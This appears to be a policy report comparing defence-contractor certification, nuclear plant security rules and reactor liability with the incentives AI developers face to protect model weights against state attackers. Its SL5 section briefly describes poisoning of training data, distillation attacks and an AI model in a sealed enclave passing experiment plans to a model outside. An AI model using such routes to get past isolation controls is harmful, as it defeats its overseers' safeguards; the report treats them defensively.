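The Pentagon's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it announced in 2019 and completed in a simpler form in 2024. CMMC keeps the NIST standard and adds ways to check whether firms meet it.

| Level | Which contractors | What they must do | Who checks, under the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those with non-public contract information but no CUI | Basic precautions, such as limiting who can use a system | The firm itself |
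| 2 | Those with CUI | The NIST standard | The firm itself or an accredited outside assessor, depending on the contract |
| 3 | Those with CUI on high-priority programmes | The NIST standard and additional measures | A Pentagon assessment centre |

An outside assessor reads the firm's policies and technical records, interviews its staff and tests some of its defences. The certificate generally lasts three years. The assessment is much more thorough than the website scans that small merchants buy to satisfy the card industry, but in both cases the firm pays its own assessor.

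Only Level 3 adds measures meant to withstand "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for skilled groups, usually working for a state, that stay inside a network for a long time. The Pentagon reserved Level 3 for high-priority programmes and expected most small businesses to need only Level 1. A shop with drawings of a fighter's fuel pump would often be at Level 2, although its customer knows that states want such drawings.

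The Pentagon may have good reason not to demand more security. It pays for much of its suppliers' security through the prices they charge, so even though it bears the loss from a breach, it will decide at some point that more protection costs too much.

### Four phases, one of which began

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. On 10 November 2025 it began to require self-assessments in new contracts. Outside audits were to follow in November 2026 and Level 3 assessments in November 2027. By November 2028, CMMC was to apply to every contract within its scope.

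On 13 July 2026 the Department of War announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that it was suspending the second phase, which had not yet started, and all later milestones. It said it would review the whole programme within 60 days. Until the suspension ends, officials may require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, and must remove outside audits and Level 3 assessments from contracts that already include them, according to the National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. Contractors must still comply with the clause and the NIST standard, and the government still carries out some assessments itself.

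Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in September that more than half of the 1,100 industry responses favoured the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). By late October the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, 2026, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*). The pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

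### What compliance costs

The Pentagon estimated that a small company would pay about $102,000 for its first outside assessment at Level 2, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor. The US Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) put a small firm's total compliance cost at up to $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment.

The estimates differ largely because the SBA counted the total cost, while the Pentagon left out the security measures themselves. The Pentagon excluded them because contractors with CUI should have had them since 2017. By the SBA's figures, a firm that assesses itself still bears nearly two-thirds of the cost. Suspending the outside audits therefore saves a firm about a third, or more if it also skips the security work because nobody will check.

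The burden is heaviest for very small firms. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told Congress that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessor and any repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That is almost $40,000 per employee. Lattie has very few sales over which to spread this cost, whereas Apple can spread the cost of a defence over hundreds of millions of phones. A newcomer must also pay before it can compete for its first contract, which favours firms that already have compliant networks.

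There were too few assessors as well. By late 2025 the Pentagon had approved 92 assessment organisations, and the Small Business Administration expected the second phase to affect more than 120,000 small businesses. If half of those needed an outside audit every three years, each organisation would have to complete about four a week. Industry executives told the reporters Lampert and Stone of waits of several months. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, warned that the Pentagon had not shown that the assessors could meet demand, and that exempting firms to get around the shortage would undermine the programme's purpose.

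### The penalty for a false assurance

Without outside audits, the government depends more on the threat of legal action against firms that lie. Its main tool is the False Claims Act, which lets it recover money from companies that knowingly bill it under false pretences.

On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which had worked on contracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The department alleged that between 2018 and 2024 the companies billed the government while knowing that they did not meet its security requirements. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) lists the alleged failures as missing security plans, inaccurate assessments and storing engineering documents with a cloud provider whose security the companies had not verified. Because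 the companies settled, these remain allegations.

The government did not allege a theft. The False Claims Act is therefore better suited to countering espionage than the card networks' liability rules are, because a missing security plan is easy to prove even if a spy leaves no trace.

The deterrent depends on how likely a firm is to be caught. A firm that could save $388,600 by lying and would pay $13 million if caught does better to be honest once the chance of getting caught exceeds 3 percent. A small shop could not pay $13 million, and if its penalty were $1 million, the chance would have to exceed 39 percent. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the administration has continued to bring such cases during the pause, so firms face some risk of being caught, but it is probably far below 39 percent.

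### Classified work

The government demands more security from companies that do classified work, but it also gives them more help. Under the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), a company may not hold classified material until the government has cleared both the company and the employees who will see it. Officials examine who owns the company, inspect its sites and warn it about foreign intelligence services.

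Government investigators vet the employees. According to Ladish, the form that applicants fill in asks about debts, past relationships and foreign contacts. A private employer could hardly demand all of this, and it has no intelligence files to check the answers against. The warnings also give a firm information it lacks. A firm that does not know a state is interested in it will underestimate the chance of an attack and spend less on security than its own interests justify.

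Ordinary suppliers under CMMC must meet the NIST standard, but their staff don't go through this vetting. Extending it to them would be slow and expensive because the government would have to investigate the staff of many thousands of small firms. It would also create more sensitive records that attackers could steal. According to Ladish, Chinese state attackers took 22 million records of this kind from the US government, along with many fingerprints. The CIA kept its records elsewhere, but China could identify CIA officers posing as diplomats because their names were missing from the stolen files.

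### Whether small firms leave

The Pentagon gave the loss of small suppliers as a main reason for the pause. The SBA said that compliance pressure had caused many firms "to leave or consider leaving" defence work, but it gave no count and did not distinguish firms that had left from those considering it. Washington Technology's *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies* (2026) reports a projection by unnamed analysts that 33,000 to 44,000 companies, or 15 to 20 percent of the total, may leave. Nobody appears to have published a count of actual departures.

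A survey by Redspin, which carries out CMMC assessments, suggests that most firms are staying. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents had reached Level 2 certification or were still working towards it despite the pause, and that few had changed their security spending. Redspin has an interest in this result, and firms that had already left would be unlikely to answer. The steady spending may also reflect pressure from the main contractors, some of which demand Level 2 from their suppliers whatever the Pentagon does.

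Some departures would make the supply chain safer. CMMC checks a standard that firms with CUI had already agreed to meet, so a firm that leaves because it can't afford to comply probably had weak security. But such a firm may also be hard to replace. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told Congress that her suppliers of specialised work such as heat treatment need full engineering drawings, and that the industry could lose essential skills if those suppliers could not comply.

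Other firms face the cost without good reason. Main contractors often require Level 2 from suppliers that handle no CUI, in case they might need to share some later. Pentagon offices also mark documents inconsistently, so a firm may have to protect a whole package of data because of one sensitive page. Lattie said that the Pentagon's task force saw clearer marking as the most promising way to reduce the number of firms affected. He and another witness also proposed secure online workspaces that many small suppliers could share to spread the cost, though these would not protect printed drawings on a workshop floor.

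### Compliance and security

Davies also argued that "Compliance doesn't equal security". An assessment shows the state of a firm's security on one day, while attackers keep changing their methods. She added that CMMC covered only data, not the machines on a production line, which a state might want to sabotage.

The card industry offers some support for her view, since Target was officially compliant when criminals hacked it. There is little evidence either way for defence contractors, because the Pentagon stopped CMMC before outside audits became widespread. Even with years of data, comparing certified firms with others would be difficult, since certified firms might report more breaches because they were better at noticing them.

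But Davies's objection applies at least as much to the self-assessments that remain. They also describe a firm's security on a single day, and the person who fills them in wants the contract. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security programmes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care to find models for AI developers. They concluded that programmes with weak checks or weak enforcement achieve less compliance and leave more gaps.

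More frequent and less predictable checks would answer Davies better than either kind of assessment. Each year, the Pentagon could pay experts to try to break into a random sample of its suppliers without telling them the date. This would test the suppliers' defences rather than their paperwork. The Pentagon, which wants the protection, would bear the cost, so a five-person firm would not have to pay before its first sale.

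## Nuclear power plants: a rule that says which attackers the owner must stop

The Pentagon can refuse to buy from a supplier with weak security, but people who buy electricity can't, because a household usually can't tell which plant its electricity came from. The people an attack on a reactor would hurt most may live next to it and buy none of its electricity. The harm to them could be many times what the plant is worth, and the owner would bear hardly any of it through lost sales.

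In the United States, the government sets the level of protection for nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency that licenses commercial reactors, describes the attackers that a plant must withstand. The owner can't get an operating licence without an approved plan for stopping them. Mitch and colleagues, who considered similar rules for AI developers, found that the bodies behind security programmes like this one believed market forces alone would not produce enough security.

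### The attacker in the rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes a threat model, called the design basis threat, that describes the attackers a plant's owner must stop. It has been part of the regulations since 1979, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*.

*Purpose and scope*, a page in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives the public version of the rule. The attackers have military training, know which equipment to destroy and are "willing to kill or be killed". They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers, arrive by land or water, and may split into several groups. Someone who works at the plant helps them, perhaps by switching off alarms or joining the fight. The owner must also prepare for a truck bomb, a boat bomb, an internal threat and a cyber attack.

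The public text leaves out the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of their bombs. Those details are in documents that only people with clearance and a need to know may read. They are secret because an attacker who knew that the guards had prepared for six people could bring ten. But the secrecy also prevents a plant's neighbours from judging whether its defences are adequate, so they must trust the NRC's judgment.

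The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff base the description on tactics that possible attackers have used, discussed or trained for, rather than on a worst case. The agency's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which explains the current rule, notes that there is no limit to the attacks someone could imagine. The guards have to keep attackers from destroying the equipment that prevents a release of radioactive material, but they don't have to defeat the attackers outright.

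### How mock attacks test the guards

The NRC tests the guards by staging attacks on the plants. A professional team plays the attackers and tries to reach a set of equipment whose destruction would release radioactive material. Both sides simulate gunfire with lasers. An inspection typically includes three mock attacks over three days, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006).

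The mock attackers can use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat, so a plant that passes may still be vulnerable to a slightly stronger force. The tests also leave out the police, who would presumably come to help in a real attack. Even so, the tests measure whether the guards stop the mock attackers, which a security questionnaire can't do.

Under an earlier version of the programme, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998, and mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of those tested, even though the owners had strengthened their security in advance. This account comes from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC. The group says the industry responded by pressing the agency to end the tests.

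Results seem to have improved after 2001, when the NRC began testing plants every three years instead of every eight. NRC officials told the GAO that plants had generally done well in the new tests, although the NRC had tested only 20 of 65 sites by November 2005. GAO staff watched three inspections. They considered one plant's ability to defend itself "at best questionable", and in another case they thought guards might have learned about the planned attack beforehand.

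More recent published ratings are less informative about the guards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues Annual Assessments for Nation's Nuclear Plants* (2026) put 90 of 95 reactors in the highest category for 2025, but this rating covers safety as well as security. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), the agency disclosed in April 2026 that it would phase out the inspections it leads, including the mock attacks. If the owners take over the tests, they will be judging guards they pay, much as defence contractors now assess their own compliance.

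### The exemption that began with Cuba

In early 1966 Florida Power & Light asked for permission to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, feared that Cuba might bomb them. He argued that the government had to consider the danger over the whole life of the reactors, which he expected to run from 1970 to 2011.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, refused to hear evidence on the matter. In September 1967, while the case was going on, it made its usual practice a formal rule. Siegel, representing himself, challenged both the rule and the permits in court. The opinion by McGowan (1968), in *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*, summarises the Commission's three reasons: that nobody could accurately predict how an enemy would attack or design a civilian plant to withstand it; that the country had always left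 defence against such attacks to the military, so that all citizens shared the cost; and that much of the relevant information was secret and did not belong in a public hearing.

The court upheld the rule. It held that Congress had expected an owner to guard against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", not against whatever weapons a foreign enemy might have in 1984. McGowan also saw a practical reason for the Commission's decision, since requiring such protection would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of atomic energy.

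The rule, 10 CFR 50.13, is still in force. It exempts owners from protecting a plant against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person" (FindLaw, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts* repeats the exemption for newer types of licence.

The argument for sharing the cost is good. If Cuba had bombed Turkey Point, it would have been because of a dispute with the United States, not with a Florida power company. But the danger also depended on where the company chose to build, and an owner that doesn't have to pay for protection against foreign attack has less reason to choose a safer site.

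### What changed after September 2001

NRC analysts follow terrorist attacks around the world and advise the agency's commissioners on whether to change the design basis threat. The agency added a truck bomb to it after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and an incident that year in which someone drove a vehicle into a nuclear site. After September 2001, the analysts proposed making the attacker stronger in several ways.

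They based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells, reasoning that a larger group would be more likely to attract attention before it could act. Some members of the public later argued that plants should prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. The NRC replied that one official report had counted the hijackings as four separate attacks, but acknowledged that the FBI had counted them as a single act by four teams. Counting four attacks gives an average of about five attackers in each, instead of 19 in one.

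In January 2003 the analysts sent a draft to other agencies, state governments and the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to several parts of it. The GAO report shows what happened to those parts.

| Part of the draft | Industry's objection | What the analysts then recommended | What the commissioners decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the truck bomb | Such a large bomb was unlikely, and some sites had too little land to keep it at a safe distance | The smaller size that the industry had proposed | Accepted the smaller size |
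| Weapons | One would make existing bullet-resistant shields obsolete; another would cost $1–7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year | Dropped several, but kept one that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s | Removed two more, including that one |
| Violent insider | Equipment would cost $2–8 million per site and extra staff $5 million a year | Kept it | Kept it, but accepted that staff screening could make it less likely |

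The extra staff needed to guard against a violent insider would have cost about $325 million a year across 65 sites. The industry said it had spent a total of just over $1.2 billion on security improvements between September 2001 and early 2006.

NRC officials said that they had changed the draft because of further analysis of intelligence, not because the industry had objected. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) did not contradict them, but it thought the process had created the appearance of industry influence. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further and told Congress that the GAO's report described "inappropriate influence". The evidence does not quite establish inappropriate influence, but the analysts had rejected the larger truck bomb partly because it would not be "reasonable or practical" to include, which is a judgment about defence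 and not about what terrorists can do. The GAO later recorded that the NRC no longer let its threat analysts collect the industry's views before making their own first assessment.

The commissioners' decisions are harder to explain by intelligence about threats. They removed two weapons, although authorities had found one in caches in the United States and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The official summary of the changes gave no reason for removing either.

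The Department of Energy has its own design basis threat for government sites where sabotage could release radioactive material. It used intelligence similar to the NRC's but settled on a more demanding list of weapons. This may be partly because the government was setting the rules for its own sites, though the sites and their guards also differ in other ways.

### Why owners need not stop an aircraft

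People asked for protection against aircraft in about 820 of the 919 public comments on the NRC's new rule. Many favoured a "beamhenge", a ring of steel beams and cables around a reactor that would break up an airliner before it hit the building.

The NRC left air attack out of the design basis threat. It argued that stopping an aircraft would take military weapons such as air defence missiles, and that a private company should not have to decide within minutes whether to shoot down a plane. Other parts of government already had the job of stopping such attacks, and tighter airport security made another hijacking less likely.

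This is a convincing argument against giving power companies missiles, but it doesn't apply to a beamhenge, which doesn't fire anything. The NRC rejected the beamhenge because it considered its existing measures sufficient. It had already ordered owners to prepare for large fires and explosions, and its studies of a few plants had found a low chance that an aircraft would both damage the reactor core and release enough radiation to affect the public. In March 2009 it also required plants to have procedures for specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

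The consumer group Public Citizen, a local peace group and the state of New York sued the agency. In *Public Citizen v. NRC*, they claimed that leaving air attacks out of the rule was arbitrary and illegal (Hall, 2009). The court disagreed. It accepted that guards could not be expected to meet every threat, and wrote that "adequate protection" does not mean "absolute protection", according to Courthouse News.

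### What a private guard force can reasonably do

The NRC's test is whether "a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend" against an attack. The word "reasonably" could refer to what guards may lawfully do, what they can do, or what their employer can afford.

The agency emphasises the first two. Private guards generally have access only to weapons that civilians may own, so requiring them to stop an attacker whom only an army could stop would make little sense. The agency says it did not consider cost when it decided how much protection was adequate, and a 1987 court ruling forbids it to do so. But it allows itself to consider cost when deciding how owners should carry out the rule.

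In its court challenge, Public Citizen argued that the word "reasonably" had let the NRC take cost into account. The GAO's account of the 2003 revision gives this some support. The NRC asked the industry what defences would cost and gave the commissioners a summary of the answers. The commissioners then asked for a study of the cost of defending against one of the weapons they had removed. One commissioner told the GAO that he had wanted to include a weapon because he thought the defence against it was affordable. The NRC's denial concerns the 2007 rule, but that rule largely made the 2003 requirements permanent.

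Some limit on cost is probably unavoidable, since an owner could always hire one more guard, but nobody can check a limit that isn't stated. The GAO recommended that the commissioners write down what makes a defence unreasonable and how they weigh each factor, largely to limit their discretion. NRC officials objected to detailed criteria because they would reduce that discretion.

The test also affects how owners and the state divide the work of defence. The design basis threat describes what attackers can do, regardless of who sent them, so guards who can stop a terrorist squad could presumably also stop foreign soldiers with the same numbers and weapons, despite the exemption. The NRC would expect the guards to keep fighting a stronger force, though less effectively, while police and federal forces responded. It declined to draw a firm line between the owner's job and the government's because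 it wanted both to use all their resources.

This division makes most sense where the state can step in. The air force can intercept an aircraft, but it doesn't guard a power plant's computers against attacks over the internet. The public rule requires owners to defend against "a cyber attack" without indicating how skilled the attacker might be. If an owner leaves the most capable foreign hackers to the government, there may be nobody in a position to stop them.

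### Who pays for the guards and who pays for a disaster

Owners hire the guards, directly or through a contractor, and pay for their weapons, training and equipment. The $1.2 billion the industry reported is about $18 million per site. Where state regulators base electricity prices on a utility's costs, customers may pay much of this.

Some commenters wanted the federal government to take over the guards. The NRC replied that it had no authority to do this, and that a plant with two separate groups of staff would be harder to run safely during an attack. A more recent provision, reproduced by CustomsMobile, describes an arrangement in which police or other armed responders from outside stop the attackers, and the plant must delay the attackers until the responders arrive. This plan needs fewer guards, but it moves some of the cost from the owner to whoever pays for the responders.

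Owners pay only part of the cost of a disaster because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits their liability to the public. Federal regulations (eCFR) require owners to have "financial protection", defined as the ability to pay damages and handle claims. For a large reactor, private insurance covers the first part of the damage. If that runs out, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to a fixed amount per reactor. Owners owe nothing beyond the combined total.

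Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack destroys a $5 billion plant and does $100 billion of harm to the public. The owner has one reactor and must pay $100 million into the common fund. Ignoring insurance on the plant itself, the owner loses $5.1 billion of the $105 billion total, or about 5 percent. It would owe the same $100 million if the attackers had hit another owner's plant, so the payment gives it hardly any reason to improve its own defences.

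The industry said that defending against one weapon would cost up to $7 million per site, plus $2 million a year. That comes to up to $47 million over 20 years, ignoring interest. At that cost, the owner gains only if the defence lowers the yearly chance of disaster by more than about 1 in 2,200. For society as a whole, a reduction of 1 in 45,000 would be enough. If the reduction falls between those two figures, the defence is worth buying for society, but the owner would not choose to buy it.

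The cap is only part of the reason, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If this company had $20 billion in assets, it could lose all of them without the Price-Anderson Act, and would gain from the defence if it reduced the risk by more than about 1 in 8,500. That incentive is stronger, but still far weaker than society would want. A rule that requires the defence can close this gap, provided the regulator does not base the requirement on the owner's costs.

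Owners have their own reason to care about security, since they could lose a very expensive plant. One site the GAO visited had installed electronic sensors on its outer perimeter without being required to. But the failures before 1998 suggest that neither the value of the plants nor the rules of the time had produced reliable defences.

### The power grid

The interests of electricity grid owners diverge from the public's in a similar way. A company that neglects its lines can black out its neighbours, who can't make it do better. For decades, US grid companies followed voluntary reliability standards that their own industry body had written.

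In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio, with no attacker involved, cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 let federal regulators enforce reliability standards, including standards for cybersecurity, and also ordered the NRC to revise its design basis threat.

The grid's security standards mostly tell companies which precautions to take, such as controlling who can get into important computer systems. The nuclear rule describes an attacker and lets each owner decide how to stop him. Checking a list of precautions costs an inspector less than staging a mock attack, but a company can complete the whole list and still lose to an attacker its writers did not anticipate.

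## Security against state-level attackers: cost and gain to an AI developer

A nuclear reactor's owner must be able to stop the attackers its regulator describes, even if doing so is unprofitable, whereas an AI developer still largely decides for itself which attackers to stop. Whether the developer will defend its model weights against a leading intelligence service therefore depends a good deal on what the defence costs and how much of the loss from a theft it would bear.

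### What SL5 demands

When RAND defined SL5 in 2024, it did not think any developer could reach that level, and some of the equipment did not exist yet. In his talk that year, Jeffrey Ladish noted RAND's suggestion that some of the research might take five years, and said he would love this to be wrong. People who had worked on the RAND study wrote in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP) that nobody is likely to build a data centre this secure without help from the US government.

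The draft standard published by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026 sets specific requirements for security against state-level attackers. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

A developer would keep its most important models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, it would store the weights in "weight enclaves", which are even more isolated and each occupy a single building. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit how much data can leave per second, so copying the weights out would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt.

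The time a thief needs to extract the weights is their size divided by the permitted output rate. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the developer wants a theft to take at least two years, it can let out about 32 kilobytes a second. That is roughly 5,000 words, enough to answer about 500 people at once at ten words a second each. This limit would be workable for a research department but not for a service with millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and they call for other controls where they are not.

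The draft therefore suits models used inside the company better than models the company sells. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes protecting trained models in use by running them at purpose-built SL5 sites. Its design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses links that can physically carry data in only one direction.

The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They would have no windows unless a safety code requires them, and nobody could bring in a wireless device. People would enter through a small space between two locked doors, so that nobody can follow a colleague in. Because computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, the racks that hold the weights would need shielding that weakens these signals by a factor of ten billion. Few commercial data centre builders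 will have done this before. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend enough protection against such signals except for classified work.

Staff fall into five levels based on what they can access. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, and the company also interviews people at the top two levels and their referees. Only staff at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort. They must enter in pairs, and they accept restrictions on where they work after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the strongest vetting a private company can feasibly do, but they leave open whether it is enough against a state.

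The chips are harder to obtain because the developer doesn't make most of them. An SL5 chip decrypts data only inside itself and can block access by the computer that controls it, so an intruder who takes over that computer still can't read the weights. Commercial chips don't yet do all of this. The chip maker has to include such features before it sends the design to the factory, so a developer has to ask for them years before the chips go on sale.

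An attacker can plant harmful examples in a model's training data, so the draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it. No known method meets this requirement, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that today's screening doesn't reliably stop a skilled attacker.

### Why this slows research

A researcher who notices something odd in a model's answers will often write a few lines of code, look at the result, and try again. The draft forbids this inside a weight enclave, where every program must be tested and digitally signed before it can run. If each round of checks took two hours, a researcher who used to try ten small changes a day would manage four.

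Large training runs would also be harder. Developers may want to spread one run over several sites, which requires the sites to exchange huge amounts of data. Under the draft, somebody has to carry any data above an enclave's limit on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that daily deliveries might work for some kinds of training, and accept that other kinds may be infeasible.

An AI developer can try to limit the burden of strict security by running code that doesn't touch the weights elsewhere on the protected network, under looser rules. An AI model in the enclave could also plan an experiment for a less capable model outside to carry out.

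Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for research ideas than for weights. Their main principle for protecting ideas is compartmentalisation, meaning that each person learns only what their own work requires. At the highest security levels, researchers' travel and communication are also limited. These measures make ideas harder to steal, but a team that doesn't know what other teams have found may spend a month repeating their mistakes.

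### Preparing now and switching on later

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of working this way by 2028 or 2029, but doesn't ask them to do so today. It also wants them to be able to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the task force's parent organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives a range of three to six months for this step.

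Preparing for SL5 now and switching it on later makes financial sense if nobody knows when SL5 will be necessary. In a hypothetical case, building and running everything now would cost $3 billion, while preparing the sites and chips would cost $600 million and switching on SL5 later would cost another $2.6 billion. If there is a 50 percent chance that the developer will need SL5, preparing first has an expected cost of $1.9 billion. Preparing first is cheaper unless that chance exceeds about 92 percent.

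Preparation has also attracted some support. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic for contributing, but note that this does not imply endorsement. In July 2026 NIST (2026) put the draft on the agenda of a workshop on data-centre security, along with a RAND standard for SL3.

However, the option gives no protection against a theft before it is used, because a developer can't recall copied weights. The developer also has to be willing to switch. It would need SL5 most when its research was moving fastest, but that is also when it would lose the most by slowing down. Preparation shortens the delay between deciding to switch and being protected, but it doesn't make the decision much easier.

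### What it might cost

Public estimates of the cost of SL5 are rough. Ladish guessed in 2024 that it would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate. If he was right, a rival with the same budget but without SL5 could spend 50% more on everything else.

IFP's essay puts full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars, without a breakdown. That figure is for government-owned sites that many parties would help to build and run, so no single company would pay all of it. Much of the money would presumably go to chips and electricity that developers would buy anyway. A developer's choice depends on the extra cost of making those sites secure, which neither estimate isolates.

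Delays caused by security measures may cost as much as walls and guards. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its value. The estimate is for delays in getting power and permits, but an equally long delay caused by security measures would cost the same. If the loss is proportional to the site's size and the length of the delay, opening a 1,000-megawatt site three months late would cost about $1.25 billion.

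Much of the cost depends on when the developer starts. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to do it. Companies are now putting up data centres at an unprecedented rate, so the chance to secure many sites at the lower cost is passing.

### What the developer itself would lose

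If a state copies the weights of a model that cost $1 billion to train, the developer still has its own copy. Its loss is the future profit that the theft takes away, not the $1 billion, and depends on what the state does with the weights.

The table uses invented figures for a model that earns its developer $10 billion a year after running costs. A better model replaces it after nine months. If a state steals the first model on the day of release and needs three months to put it to use, the last six months of earnings, or $5 billion, are at risk. SL5 costs an extra $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 50 to 10 percent.

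| What the state does with the weights | Share of sales lost | Developer's loss | Yearly gain from SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses them secretly for spying or weapons research | None | None | None |
| Gives them to a company at home, which competes for foreign customers | 4% | $200 million | $80 million |
| Publishes them for anyone to use | 40% | $2 billion | $800 million |

SL5 pays for itself only if a theft would cost the developer more than $2.5 billion, and none of these cases reaches that amount. The last one comes close, but many businesses would hesitate to run stolen weights, and a state that put so much effort into stealing them may prefer not to share them.

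Models also age quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, t months after a model cost C to train, somebody who knew the latest methods could match it for

C × 2^(−t/8)

A competitor could thus match a model that cost $1 billion for about $350 million after one year and $125 million after two, even if chips did not improve. A stolen model loses its value just as fast. A spy who stays inside the network and copies each new model does far more damage than a single theft, so detecting intruders may be worth more to a developer than making the first theft impossible.

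Rivals can also imitate a model without stealing it, through distillation, in which they send a strong model many questions and train their own on its answers. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), people speculate that distillation helped Chinese developers build DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. China rejects the accusations. Anthropic bans accounts it catches doing this and shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training. But imitators can also buy records of conversations from other services whose customers used the model legitimately.

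If imitators would have taken three of the four percentage points in the table's second case anyway, the theft costs the developer only $50 million. SL5 would not prevent the other $150 million in losses, because the developer has to reveal its model's answers to the customers who buy them.

Research ideas can also leak, even when the weights are well guarded. The speaker in the talk *Security* recalls a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip designs. A state with enough computing power and stolen know-how could train its own model and would have less need for anyone else's weights. A developer that wants to keep its lead therefore has to pay to protect both its weights and its research ideas.

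Finally, many leading Chinese developers publish their weights. Anyone can already use these models, so a thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best free one, for example six months of progress.

### What other people would lose

By the same reasoning, theft might seem not to matter much to anyone, because if capabilities become cheap so quickly, states and criminals will soon have them whatever developers do.

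In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, written for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models actors who each compare what an AI capability is worth to them with the cost of acquiring it. As hardware and methods improve and knowledge spreads, the cost falls and more actors find the capability worth acquiring. Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar measures delay the spread of a capability but may never contain it permanently. He recommends using the delay to build defences and to control whatever else an attacker needs to turn a model into a weapon.

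Guarding weights also delays others from matching a model, and the length of the delay depends on who would otherwise get the weights. By the formula above, a group with $100 million to spend would have to wait about 27 months to match a model that cost $1 billion to train. Obtaining stolen weights would remove that wait. A state with $1 billion, plenty of chips and good researchers could build its own model straight away, so it would gain much less from the theft. The greatest danger may therefore come from a state that is short of chips or ideas, or from one that passes the weights on or loses them to somebody else. Coruna, the iPhone attack kit, spread in roughly this way from a surveillance company's customer to criminals.

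Twenty-seven months is a long time if the model can help make a biological weapon. To continue the example, suppose that a theft has a 5 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm to the public before others could have matched the model anyway. This adds an expected public loss of $5 billion. If the developer itself loses $200 million, it bears about 4 percent of the total. SL5 would then save society some $2.1 billion a year, twice what it costs, but the developer would still lose money by buying it.

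The 5 percent figure is made up, and the conclusion depends on it. At 1 percent, SL5 would cost society more than it saved. Someone who considers current models fairly harmless can consistently oppose SL5 for those models and still want it to be available for later ones.

### The argument that firms will stop short

Ladish and IFP's essay both conclude that developers will not reach SL5 if left to themselves. Put together, the case has four premises:

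1. SL5 costs a great deal.
2. Most of the harm from a theft falls on others.
3. Customers do not pay for protection against that harm.
4. Rivals that go without SL5 gain ground on a developer that adopts it.

If all four are true, a developer that follows its commercial interest will stop at a lower level of security. Its managers might still go further to prevent harm, as Ladish thinks they should, but he expected that some companies would not.

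### Could AI make the defence cheap?

Today's estimates assume that people do most of the security work. AI models can already find flaws in software, and an AI developer has better models and more of them than almost anyone else. It could use them to check every program that enters the secure enclave that holds its model weights, and to rewrite old code that nobody has time to fix. Cutting a check from two hours to two minutes would remove much of the delay to research.

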